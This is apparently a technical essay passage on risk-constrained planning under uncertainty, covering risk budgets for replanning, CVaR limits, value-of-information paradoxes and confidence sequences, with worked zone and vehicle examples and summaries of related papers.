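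The vehicle calculates this charge from its belief before the next observation, so it can't assume that the observation will be favorable. For later steps it may use rougher, more optimistic predictions. These may lead to a worse plan, but they can't make the vehicle exceed its budget, because it charges only for the action it is about to take. Huang and colleagues prove that if some plan initially fits the budget ρ₀, the collision probability over T steps is at most ρ₀ + rT. A driver with such a budget would use 0.1 on the first curve of the racetrack and take the second at 70.

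The first experiment simulates a vehicle at a T-junction in a truck yard while another vehicle turns left. The limit on collisions is 0.01, and each planner drives 1,000 trials. Lower navigation costs are better.

| Planner | Collision rate | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan, never revised | 0.007 | 24.68 |
| Resetting | 0.001 | 24.18 |
| Resetting with optimistic predictions | 0.015 | 23.87 |
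| Risk budget | 0.010 | 24.02 |

The resetting planner did not overrun the limit, and it had the lowest collision rate of the four. Huang and colleagues point out that this scenario contains only one risky event, so, unlike in the racetrack example, the planner had no second curve on which to use a fresh allowance. The planner also predicted the future as if it would make no more observations, which made it overly careful. Even so, the risk they recorded over time sometimes exceeded the budget of 0.01.

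The planner that exceeded the limit assumed that it would always receive the most likely observations, which made its forecasts too confident. Its excess collisions are therefore better evidence about optimistic belief updates than about resetting. The evidence is also fairly weak, because although 15 collisions is 50% more than the limit allows, a planner with a true rate of 0.01 would have at least that many in about 8% of experiments this size. The risk-budget planner's rate of exactly 0.010 could also easily have come out slightly above the limit, so the reason to trust the budget is the proof rather than this result.

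The experiment does show that the budget is useful. Among the planners whose collision rate stayed within the limit, the one with the budget had the lowest cost because it used the risk it was allowed.

A second experiment involved three trucks and a limit of one in a million. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 trials, but 1,000 trials are far too few to test such a limit. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the resetting planner's.

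Huang and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a real truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles. The risk budget started at 0.00001 and grew by 0.000001 per step, and the truck replanned 20 times a second. If every replan counts as a step, the budget grows by 0.072 per hour. This growth hardly matters in a short demonstration, but it amounts to slowly resetting the budget. For a long shift, the designer would need to choose the growth rate as carefully as the initial budget.

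### A test for any replan

An agent can also protect the margin without keeping a running account. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove that it is enough to switch plans only when the new plan's violation probability from the current state is no higher than the old plan's.

The proof is by induction on the number of replans. The total violation probability is an average over all the situations in which the agent might replan, so switching to a plan that is no riskier than the current one in each of those situations can't raise it. The same reasoning applies to the next replan, with the revised plan as the new baseline, so the total never rises above that of the first plan.

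On the racetrack, the old plan takes the second curve at 70 and has no remaining risk, so the test rules out taking it at 90. The agent can always pass the test by keeping its old plan. This is an advantage over resetting, which may leave an agent in a bad branch with no permitted plan.

Wang and Gros also let the agent spend slack in the first plan. The new plan's probability of staying safe may fall to a fraction γ of the old plan's, as long as the product of all these fractions and the first plan's probability of staying safe still meets the limit. In the zone example, the first plan is safe with probability 0.98 and the limit requires 0.95, so for a single replan γ can be as low as 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. The agent may then take a risk of up to 0.224 after a sign and 0.031 without one. These risks average 0.05 and are close to the 0.23 and 0.03 that Chow and Pavone's rule gives.

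If violations can go unnoticed, the test should compare the probability of any violation during the whole episode, including the part already completed. Suppose the agent has already walked through zone A, which it now thinks is forbidden with probability 0.2. Its old plan goes back through A, and a new plan goes through zone B instead, which is forbidden with probability 0.1, independently of A. The new plan lowers the future risk from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the probability of any violation during the episode from 0.2 to 0.28. This is because going through B can add a violation to a run that doesn't already have one, while going back through A can't.

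The agent should therefore compare the two plans by the probability of any violation in the episode, past or future, given what it knows now. This uses hindsight, which caused the overrun in the ten-zone example. Hindsight is harmless here because both plans share the same past and the agent compares them with each other rather than with δ.

Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, apply the same idea to limits set separately for each time step. At every step, their controller calculates the probability, given all disturbances so far, that the previous plan will satisfy each future constraint. The new plan must satisfy each constraint with at least that probability. They prove that the controller always has a permitted plan and meets the original limits, and note that this part of their method also works for nonlinear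 systems.

Fiacchini and colleagues criticize controllers that check their constraints on a predicted state and ignore the measured one. They object to relying on guarantees from the start of a trip, arguing that insurance against a flat tire is useless once you have a puncture and need to fix the tire. The comparison test avoids part of this criticism because it judges both plans from the agent's actual state. A driver with a puncture would compare driving on with stopping to fix it, and stopping would pass easily.

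The rest of the criticism still applies, since the test doesn't require the driver to stop. If the old plan is very dangerous in the current state, almost any new plan will pass. Bartos and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case, where the previous plan is certain to break a limit on the control input, the new plan may use inputs of any size. The test protects only the total, so a designer who wants caution after bad news has to add a separate limit for each belief.

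Replans triggered only by rising risk tend not to use up the original safety margin. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) describes a robot that moves among obstacles and looks for a new plan when the predicted risk of its current one exceeds a budget. The new plan must fit the budget, so its predicted risk is lower than that of the plan it replaces. In a test where prediction errors changed along the route, replanning cut collisions by 83% compared with using the same safety filter alone.

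Even so, nothing limits the robot's total risk over a run. As the robot moves, each new plan covers new stretches of the route, and the risk budget applies to them anew. In a crowded test environment, the robot replanned about 35 times per run. Suganda and Hu state that their certificate covers one fixed plan given the current information and does not guarantee the safety of the whole run.

Replanning can also provide a margin that the first plan lacked. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) studies agents that share a limited resource, such as houses drawing heat from one power supply. Plans that respect the limit only on average regularly exceed it. The paper's agents replan if their next joint action would exceed the limit or if the forecast drifts too far from what the plan assumed, and they never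 exceed the limit. This works because the agents know the limit, can calculate how much the next action will use, and always have a safe alternative. An agent that is unsure of the constraint can't check its next action this way.

### When the limit is on CVaR

Even a single replan before any risk is taken can break the original CVaR limit, because the CVaR at the start can be higher than the average of the CVaRs in the branches. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* proves that it is always at least that average. Keeping every branch within the limit therefore keeps their average within it, but the CVaR at the start can still exceed the limit.

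Suppose α = 0.1 and the limit is 10. In branch A, which has probability 0.9, the new plan costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. In branch B, the new plan always costs 10. The CVaR is 10 in both branches, so both plans are permitted. At the start, however, the worst tenth of outcomes combines the rare cost of 1,000 from branch A with costs of 10 from branch B, so the CVaR is 18.9, which exceeds the limit.

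If costs are never negative, a single replan of this kind can't raise the total CVaR much further. Setting the threshold u to the limit d in the minimisation formula shows that the total CVaR is at most 2d. Resetting a CVaR limit like that of Enwerem and colleagues still protects the violation probability in this case, because the limit keeps that probability at or below α in every branch.

To protect the CVaR itself, the agent can keep the original threshold. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) uses the fact that a plan meets a CVaR limit d exactly when some threshold u satisfies

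u + E[(C − u)⁺] / α ≤ d

If the agent fixes a threshold u at which the first plan meets the limit, the limit becomes a cap on the expected excess over u. Expected excess averages across branches, so the comparison test works as before. A new plan is acceptable if its expected excess, including costs already incurred, is no higher than the old plan's. The test is sufficient but not necessary, because a plan that fails it might still meet the limit with a different threshold.

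In the zone example, with α = 0.1, a limit of 3 and u = 0, the detour fails the test after the sign, so the agent should not switch to it. This is correct for this limit, because an agent that always switched would exceed it. The detour fails because the example counts it as a cost. If C measured only violations, the detour would have no excess and would pass.

*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) develops another way for predictive controllers to keep a CVaR limit in linear systems. It extends an earlier method that constrains only the nominal state and leaves a margin for error. In the extended method, the margin is the CVaR of the error, which can be calculated in advance because the controller's choices don't affect it. The CVaR of the actual state, which is the nominal state plus the error, then stays within the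 limit however often the controller replans.

Schießl and colleagues remark that this is "not obvious", because the nominal state depends on past disturbances. Their guarantee covers the CVaR of the state at each moment, so it doesn't limit the total cost of an episode. It also assumes the constraint is known. If the agent were still learning the constraint, its actions could affect what it learned, and the error would no longer be independent of its choices.

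## Whether the planner gains from learning about the constraint

An agent can seek evidence about a constraint by slowing down to read a sign, sending a camera ahead or asking the person who set the rules. If this adds no cost, an agent that minimises expected cost provably never does worse by seeking the evidence, because it can ignore what it learns. The result fails for some agents that minimise CVaR. In the zone example, they would accept an added cost to avoid seeing the sign.

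### Good's argument

I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Let a be the action the agent would take without further evidence. After evidence i, which has probability pᵢ, the agent can still take a, or it can switch to an action with a lower expected cost. Therefore

Σ pᵢ · (lowest expected cost given i) ≤ Σ pᵢ · E[C_a | i] = E[C_a]

The left side is the expected cost of looking first, and the right side is the expected cost of acting at once.

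In the zone example, this agent enters whether or not it sees a sign, so looking leaves its expected cost at 0.2. If the detour cost 1 instead of 4, the agent would take it after seeing a sign, and looking would lower its expected cost to 0.1.

Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the proof also assumes the agent can tell what its evidence is. Suppose a clock hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4, and a glance rules out only the opposite one. If the hand is at 1, the agent is left with 1, 2 and 4, so it becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. It will then accept a bet on "even" that wins 0.40 if right and loses 0.60 if wrong. If the hand is at 2 or 4, it will accept the same bet on "odd". An agent that glances therefore always loses 0.60, while one that doesn't glance declines both bets.

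### The price of seeing the sign

Now suppose the agent minimises CVaR at α = 0.1. If it cannot see the sign, it enters, with a CVaR of 2. If it sees the sign and solves the problem again, it switches to the detour and ends up with a CVaR of 4, as does the nested planner.

Looking at the sign therefore doubles the risk under each agent's initial measure. A guaranteed extra cost raises CVaR by the same amount, so either agent would accept a longer route with an extra cost of up to 2 to avoid passing the sign. The committed planner looks and enters anyway, and its CVaR stays at 2. Looking can't raise its CVaR, because the planner can still carry out any plan it could have followed without looking.

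The loss depends on how informative the sign is. In the next table, a forbidden zone always has a sign, and we vary how often an allowed zone has one by mistake. The last three columns give the risk at the start. For the nested planner, this is the nested value.

| Evidence | Probability of a sign | Probability forbidden after a sign | Committed | Re-solved | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
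| Very weak sign | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Original sign | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Good sign | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Perfect sign | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All three agents gain 1.2 from a perfect sign, compared with 0.12 for an agent that minimises expected cost. The sign makes the re-solving agent worse off only if it raises the probability of a forbidden zone to between 0.04 and 0.4. At lower probabilities the agent ignores the sign, and at higher ones the detour also lowers the CVaR calculated at the start.

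Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, finds a similar pattern for agents that judge a policy by its worst expected value over a set of probability distributions, as CVaR effectively does. The agent chooses a complete policy in advance and can choose one that ignores the evidence, so free information never has negative value. It can even be worth more to this agent than to an expected-value agent using any single distribution from the set.

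The nested planner dislikes even the very weak sign. It enters either way, but its measured risk rises from 2 to 3.3 because it applies CVaR once more. Jian Li (2015) studies this kind of aversion to partial information and proves that a dynamically consistent decision-maker has it exactly when their preferences satisfy a condition closely related to ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) models people with nested preferences who would rather learn everything at once, and cites experimental evidence that people are more risk averse when uncertainty resolves gradually.

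### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz asked what people should do if they know their preferences will change. Later writers distinguish three attitudes, and each leads to different behaviour at the sign.

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that it will abandon that plan. It walks past the sign expecting a CVaR of 2 and ends up with 4. It may also waste money preparing for a plan it won't carry out. Suppose that before setting out, the agent can spend 0.5 on padding that halves the cost of a violation to 5. Entering regardless of the sign would then have a CVaR of 1.5, so the naive agent buys the padding. But after a sign, entering has a CVaR of 5, so the agent takes the detour. Without a sign, the zone is certainly allowed and the padding is useless. In every run the agent is 0.5 worse off than if it had planned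 the detour and bought nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an example of this type to argue that naive choice is irrational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, disagrees with most of their paper but accepts this point.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when it plans. It chooses the best plan "among those [s]he will actually follow" (Strotz, quoted by Siniscalchi). It doesn't buy the padding, because it knows it will take the detour, but it will pay to avoid the sign.

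A resolute agent keeps to its original plan. It buys the padding, looks at the sign and enters, for a CVaR of 1.5. Ye argues that more evidence never hurts an agent that is certain to be resolute, because better evidence makes more plans possible. Someone who follows a weather forecast that is 90% reliable can carry an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, which is impossible with an 80% forecast. They can also do exactly as well as someone who follows the 80% forecast, by carrying an umbrella with probability 7/8 when their own forecast predicts rain and 1/8 when it doesn't. The better forecast allows every plan that the worse one does, so its best plan is at least as good.

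This argument assumes that the agent values a plan only by its results, so it doesn't cover the nested planner. For that planner, entering regardless has a risk of 2 if the agent never sees the sign and 10 if it does.

### Equilibrium policies

Economists and control theorists formalise sophisticated choice as a game between the agent's present and future selves. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023) gives a definition from Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci. Let J_t(x; u, u*) be the cost, as judged at time t in state x, of taking action u now and following the policy u* afterwards. The policy is an equilibrium if, at every time and in every state,

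J_t(x; u*_t(x), u*) ≤ J_t(x; u, u*) for every available action u

No self can do better by changing only its own action. Each self may still prefer a different overall plan, but it cannot impose that plan on the others.

The agent can find an equilibrium by backward induction, starting from the last decision. Suppose the agent first reaches a fork where one road passes the sign and the other avoids it at an extra cost of 1.

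1. After a sign, entering has a CVaR of 10 and the detour has 4, so the agent will take the detour.
2. On the same road without a sign, entering costs 0, so the agent will enter.
3. On the other road, entering adds 2 to the CVaR and the detour adds 4, so the agent will enter.
4. At the fork, the road past the sign therefore has a CVaR of 4, and the other road has 1 + 2 = 3. The agent takes the road without the sign.

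Foresight closes half the gap between the naive agent's 4 and the resolute agent's 2. Without the fork, the equilibrium would be the same as re-solving the problem at the sign, because foresight helps only if the agent has an earlier decision to change.

In continuous time there is no single next decision to start from. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci derived equations for this case in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) by an informal argument that shrinks the time steps to zero. They called a general proof of that limit an open problem and "probably very hard". *Quantitative Convergence of Markov Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Controlled Diffusions* (2026) proves the limit for a class of problems with a sufficiently smooth equilibrium, and shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the time step.

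### The dispute in decision theory

Decision theorists have debated since the 1980s whether a rational agent could be in this position. The debate starts from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. CVaR violates this axiom in the zone example. After seeing a sign, the agent prefers the detour to entering, but it prefers entering when either choice would apply with only a 10% chance and the cost would otherwise be zero.

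Siniscalchi explains that an agent can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom to depart from expected utility, but not all three. Consequentialism here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency is decision theorists' name for time consistency of a policy.

Peter Hammond keeps the two principles and rejects criteria like CVaR, because he holds that an agent that satisfies both principles must maximise expected utility.

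Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism instead. He compares it to snipping off the part of a decision tree that the agent has already passed. In his view, an agent whose preferences depend on the whole tree has no reason to do this, because a risk it bore still matters even if nothing came of it. By this reasoning, which underlies the committed planner, an agent at the sign should still take into account the runs in which no sign appeared.

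Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, sides with Hammond, with a simple argument. Suppose the agent can take a free look before it chooses. If it looks, it knows it will take the detour if it sees a sign, so looking amounts to choosing the detour plan. If it doesn't look, it will enter. It prefers entering to the detour plan, so it turns down free information. Wakker shows that any violation of independence leads to such a case, and thinks a good theory of rational choice should rule this out.

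According to Wakker, the argument assumes only that the agent will choose what it prefers at the time and can foresee this, not that the agent is dynamically consistent. A resolute agent doesn't choose this way, so Machina can escape the conclusion. Wakker also admits that his defence may look circular, and that his paper can be read as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

Lara Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that gathering evidence can be irrational if the risk of it being misleading outweighs the likely benefit. The warning sign fits this description, since four out of five signs stand at an allowed zone. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

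Al-Najjar and Weinstein extend the criticism to ambiguity aversion. In their version of Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an ambiguity-averse person looks foolish however they handle later decisions. Naive people choose options that are worse in every outcome, sophisticated people avoid information, and people who stick to their plans let past spending affect their choices. In one example of the last problem, a person can invest an amount S to win 10 if a drawn ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, they then bet on black or red. With S = 3 they invest and later bet on red, but if S is above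 10/3 they don't invest and later bet on black, although the two later decisions differ only in the money already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that ambiguity-averse preferences are a mistake. The committed CVaR planner also lets past costs affect its choices, because it carries them forward and may enter the zone only because they were high.

Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and defends the sophisticated agent. Refusing to look changes both what the agent knows and which of its preferences will control the decision. The agent may value the information but still turn it down because it values commitment more. A fair test of its attitude to information would let it commit to a plan whether or not it looks. If it still preferred not to look, one could say it disliked information.

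The agent that re-solves a static CVaR passes this test, because committing to enter has a CVaR of 2 whether or not the agent looks. The nested planner fails it, because looking raises the risk it calculates for the same plan from 2 to 10. The nested planner satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency without minimising expected cost, but it violates the assumption that plans with the same results in every outcome are equally good, which Siniscalchi calls reduction.

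Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that wanting commitment makes sense for a smoker, who can't reason a craving away, but not for someone who can change how they think about uncertainty. Siniscalchi rejects the distinction, since a person may reflect on their preferences and keep them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point is stronger for software, because a designer can change the replanning rule and doesn't need to build an agent that avoids information to protect itself from its own later decisions.

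### Asking a person or inspecting a region

An agent that reapplies a probability limit at every belief can also have a reason not to seek information. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the agent can ask a person a question whose answer is as informative as the sign. If it doesn't ask, it enters at a risk of 0.02 and never takes a detour. If it asks, it must take the detour in a tenth of runs, which adds 0.4 to the average cost. With a limit of 0.01, it would have to take the detour in every run unless it asked, so asking would lower the average cost by 3.6.

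If the agent would not otherwise be allowed to enter a zone, an answer about the constraint can only grant permission, so the agent has a reason to ask. But if it would already be allowed to enter, an answer can only take that permission away, so it has a reason not to ask about the zones where it might commit a violation.

This problem arises only if the planner foresees its own later choices. Wang and Zhou's online agent, for example, plans as though its belief will never change, so it has no reason to avoid a sign or to look for one. More foresight could make such an agent better at seeking useful information, but also better at avoiding unwelcome information.

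Whether learning helps also depends on how the planner assigns costs to hidden states. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) describes a planner that uses nested CVaR but assigns each action its expected cost under the current belief. Under this rule, entering the zone without looking costs 0.2. If the agent will see the original sign first, entering after it costs 2, which is still less than the detour, and the nested value at the start is 2 with α = 0.1. Even a perfect sign raises the value from 0.2 to 0.8. The planner averages over anything it will never find out but focuses on the worst tenth of what it might learn, so uncertainty seems less risky when it stays unresolved.

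A designer can avoid these incentives by making the inspection compulsory. If the agent has a static CVaR objective, the designer can instead have it carry its original threshold forward, so that looking can't leave it worse off. Based on the figures in the table, a nested planner should accept an inspection that raises the probability of a forbidden zone above 0.4 when it finds something, but not one that usually produces a vague warning.

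### The experimental evidence

No published experiment appears to measure whether an artificial planner with a CVaR or nested objective will give something up to avoid free evidence. A simple test would offer the planner a road with a sign and a slightly longer road without one.

The closest results come from studies of people and animals. Gagne and Dayan, who compared the three agents on the ledge, also fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a game where the chances of winning drifted over time. The model fitted about 40% of the people better than a model based on average rewards did. In a simulation of the CVaR model, a player whose usual option had stopped giving rewards switched to a less familiar one after 10 trials at α = 1 and after 13 at α = 0.1. The later switch at α = 0.1 shows reluctance to try an uncertain option, which is different from refusing information. Gagne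 and Dayan note that they did not study information gathering.

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, come closer. They modelled 26 mice exploring an unfamiliar object in an open arena. Each simulated mouse had a belief about the danger of a predator, updated it after every safe visit and planned with nested CVaR. Twelve mice soon became confident and later visited less, while five became confident and kept visiting. The other nine made only short, cautious approaches. In the model, these timid mice generally had a lower α and a more pessimistic prior that was slow to change. They never stayed long enough to learn that the object was safe, although the model predicts that they eventually would have.

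However, Shen and Dayan found that a risk-neutral model fitted the behaviour equally well if each mouse had its own prior, while differences in α alone could not explain it. A mouse also had to approach the object to get evidence, so one that expected predators would have kept its distance whatever its attitude to information.

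## What happens when the posterior is wrong

The guarantees described so far are averages over the agent's own beliefs. When an agent calculates that a plan has a violation probability of 0.02, 2% of runs will end in a violation only if the agent's prior and its model of the evidence are right. In that case the violation probability is a martingale, with no predictable drift as evidence arrives. The rules for charging risk and for comparing an old plan with a new one rely on this martingale property.

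Suppose the agent believes, as before, that zones are forbidden with probability 0.02, but the true figure in the district where it works is 0.06. It correctly estimates how often stray signs stand at allowed zones. A sign now appears in 13.7% of runs, and each one raises the agent's probability to 0.2, so its average belief after looking is 0.027 instead of 0.02. The agent also underestimates the risk of entering after a sign, which it counts as 0.2 when it is actually 0.44. If it enters whether or not it sees a sign, 6% of runs end in a violation, which exceeds its 5% limit even though it calculates a risk of 2%.

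A designer with records of many runs can look for such drift, but the agent's beliefs can be wrong even without it. For example, if stray signs were also rarer than the agent thinks, appearing in only 4.3% of allowed zones, signs would appear in exactly 10% of runs and the average belief would stay at 0.02. The designer would then discover the error only by checking which zones were forbidden.

### Errors that come from demonstrations

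An expert may avoid a place because it is inconvenient. The agent in the earlier corridor example assumed that permitted experts avoid the corridor 30% of the time, so three detours raised its probability that the corridor was off limits from 0.1 to 0.80. If the corridor is only out of the way, and permitted experts avoid it 90% of the time, the correct probability is 0.13. The agent's belief also drifts in this case, since one demonstration raises it on average from 0.1 to 0.25.

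Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulate two experts crossing a grid. One prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and water is off limits to both. Their method separates the experts' preferences from their shared constraint and correctly marks the water as forbidden, but it also marks some ordinary tiles that neither expert visited. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, about 13% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were allowed, and it missed about 4.5% of the forbidden ones. Setting the method's threshold too low makes it treat tiles the experts merely disliked as forbidden, while setting it too high makes it miss real constraints.

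Wrongly marking a tile as permitted is more dangerous than wrongly marking it as forbidden, which mostly wastes time. Suppose an agent expects experts who are permitted to use a corridor to avoid it 90% of the time, when they actually avoid it 30% of the time. The agent will then put the probability that the corridor is forbidden at 0.13 when it should be 0.80. If the agent also assumes that experts never break a rule, seeing one careless expert in the corridor reduces that probability to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

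*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies the related problem of inferring rewards. It proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better inferences.

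More demonstrations don't always correct a wrong posterior. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish a forbidden region from the larger region where entering it has become inevitable. A careful driver, for example, avoids both hitting a tree and getting into a position where hitting it is unavoidable. A posterior over these two possible constraints would therefore stay equal to the prior. The larger region also depends on the vehicle. In the paper's simulations, a car with weaker controls produced a larger inferred region, so a more agile robot that learned from that car would avoid places it could safely use. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from vehicles that handle differently and keeping only the area where the inferred regions overlap.

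### Safe on average, unsafe when the zone is forbidden

Even if the prior and the evidence model are right, the average risk can be low while the risk under one particular constraint is high. Suppose a zone is forbidden with probability 0.2. The agent keeps gathering evidence and enters if that probability ever falls to 0.05. By its own calculations, it never takes a risk above 5%.

Now suppose the zone really is forbidden. Take the odds that it is allowed, meaning the probability that it is allowed divided by the probability that it is forbidden. They start at 0.8/0.2 = 4 and must reach 0.95/0.05 = 19 before the agent enters. In a forbidden zone these odds keep a constant average as evidence arrives. Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to any quantity that is never negative and whose average never rises. The probability that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value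 divided by that level. The probability that the agent ever enters the forbidden zone is therefore at most

4/19 = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21

A single inspection can reach this bound. Suppose a camera always reports an allowed zone as clear, but reports a forbidden zone as clear 4 times out of 19. A clear report then lowers the probability that the zone is forbidden to exactly 0.05, and the agent enters. The expected results over 1,000 runs are as follows.

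| | Runs | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Zone forbidden | 200 | 42 |
| Zone allowed | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 842 |

The 42 violations are 5% of the entries and 4.2% of all runs, so the agent meets its limit on average. But it enters 21% of the forbidden zones.

This matters most if the prior is wrong. At a site where 60% of zones are forbidden, the same agent commits a violation in 12.6% of runs. If every zone is forbidden, the rate is 21%, which is the maximum as long as the agent is right about the camera's error rates. To bring the rate for forbidden zones down to 5%, the agent would have to wait until its probability that a zone is forbidden fell to about 0.012.

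Statisticians have debated the same issue as optional stopping, the practice of looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeat and extend simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, in which a researcher collects data until the odds between two hypotheses reach 10 to 1. The researcher's odds remain accurate on average because the simulation draws the unknown quantities from the researcher's own prior. De Heide and Grünwald find that the odds are usually inaccurate when those quantities are fixed at particular values. They argue that only someone whose prior adequately represents their real beliefs can fully handle optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) likewise concludes that whether optional stopping is a problem depends on the models, the priors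 and the goal of the analysis.

### Confidence sets valid at all times

A designer can protect against whichever constraint is true by having the agent keep a set of constraints that are still plausible. An ordinary 95% confidence set contains the truth with probability 0.95 at one time chosen in advance. An agent that replans uses a new set after each observation, and a single set that leaves out the true constraint may send it into a forbidden zone. The chance of at least one such error grows with each replan, much as risk builds up under resetting. The agent is also most likely to act when the evidence looks unusually favourable, which is when such an error is most likely.

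A confidence sequence is a series of sets C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

P(θ* is in C_t at every time t) ≥ 1 − η

where θ* is the true constraint and η is the permitted error rate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the crucial difference is that "at every time" comes inside the probability statement. One error allowance of η covers the whole episode, so the agent can replan as often as it likes, and at moments it chooses by looking at the data.

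Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, construct such a sequence from the posterior. For each candidate θ, they divide its prior probability by its current posterior probability, and keep θ as long as this ratio is below 1/η. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for the true constraint is an average, weighted by the prior, of how much better each candidate g has predicted the evidence than the truth has. The next observation y multiplies the term for g by p(y | g)/p(y | θ*), and the expected value of that factor is

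Σ p(y | θ*) · p(y | g) / p(y | θ*) = Σ p(y | g) = 1

The ratio for the true constraint therefore starts at 1, and its average stays at 1. The same calculation explains why the odds in the previous example had a constant average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/η is at most η. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives a similar proof. If a zone has a prior probability of 0.2 of being forbidden and η = 0.05, the agent has to treat "forbidden" as plausible until its posterior probability falls to 0.01.

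The confidence sequence's guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, provided the prior doesn't rule out the truth. Neiswanger and Ramdas simulated an algorithm that learned an unknown function from a wrong prior. After three observations, the ordinary Bayesian range was narrow and missed the true function, and it still missed it after 60. The confidence sequence began very wide and narrowed as observations arrived.

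However, the sets are wider than necessary if the prior is right. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software for running AI agents, reports a 95% upper bound on one rate that rose from 0.066, valid for a sample size fixed in advance, to 0.192 when the bound had to hold at every sample size.

Agents also choose their observations based on earlier ones, which invalidates many standard methods. In *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023) compare each candidate with a running estimate that uses only earlier data. They drop a candidate once the running estimate has given the observations more than 1/η times the likelihood that the candidate gives them. The coverage guarantee for the resulting confidence sets holds however the agent chooses its observations, and even if the estimate is poor, although a poor estimate makes the sets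 larger.

All these methods assume that the likelihood is right, which for demonstrations means the model of the expert, so an agent using them can still mistake convenience for a rule. In the corridor example with η = 0.05, the agent would rule out "allowed" after seeing five experts in a row walk around the corridor. If permitted experts actually avoid it 90% of the time, five in a row will do so with probability 0.59, so the true error rate is at least 59% instead of 5%. Neiswanger and Ramdas report that raising the likelihood to a power, which can make each observation count for less, gives some protection against a wrong model. They also say that inference is essentially impossible if both the prior and the model are arbitrarily wrong.

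### A failure limit under every plausible model

The agent can require its plan to stay within the risk limit under every constraint in a set of plausible ones. In the original zone example, this rules out entering after a sign, because the sign makes it more plausible that the zone is forbidden, and entering a forbidden zone is certain to be a violation. The agent plans the detour from the start and takes it.

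*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests a guardrail of this kind. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then rejects any action that is too dangerous under at least one of the theories it kept. If the fraction is small enough compared with the true theory's prior, the true theory is likely to stay in the set at all times.

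In the test, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a small share, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With a large share, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With an intermediate share, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior.

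In *Distinguish or Homogenize* (September 2026), Guo and Wang proposed a planner that can reduce this loss from caution by changing the situation so that the uncertainty matters less. In their example, a robot in a mine may be facing either methane or smoke and has 14% of its battery left. It can use 6% to test the gas, or the same amount to open ventilation doors, which makes one exit route work in either case. It doesn't have enough power to do both.

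At each decision, the planner follows these steps:

1. It forms a confidence set of possible faults that is valid at all times and misses the true fault with probability at most δ_c.
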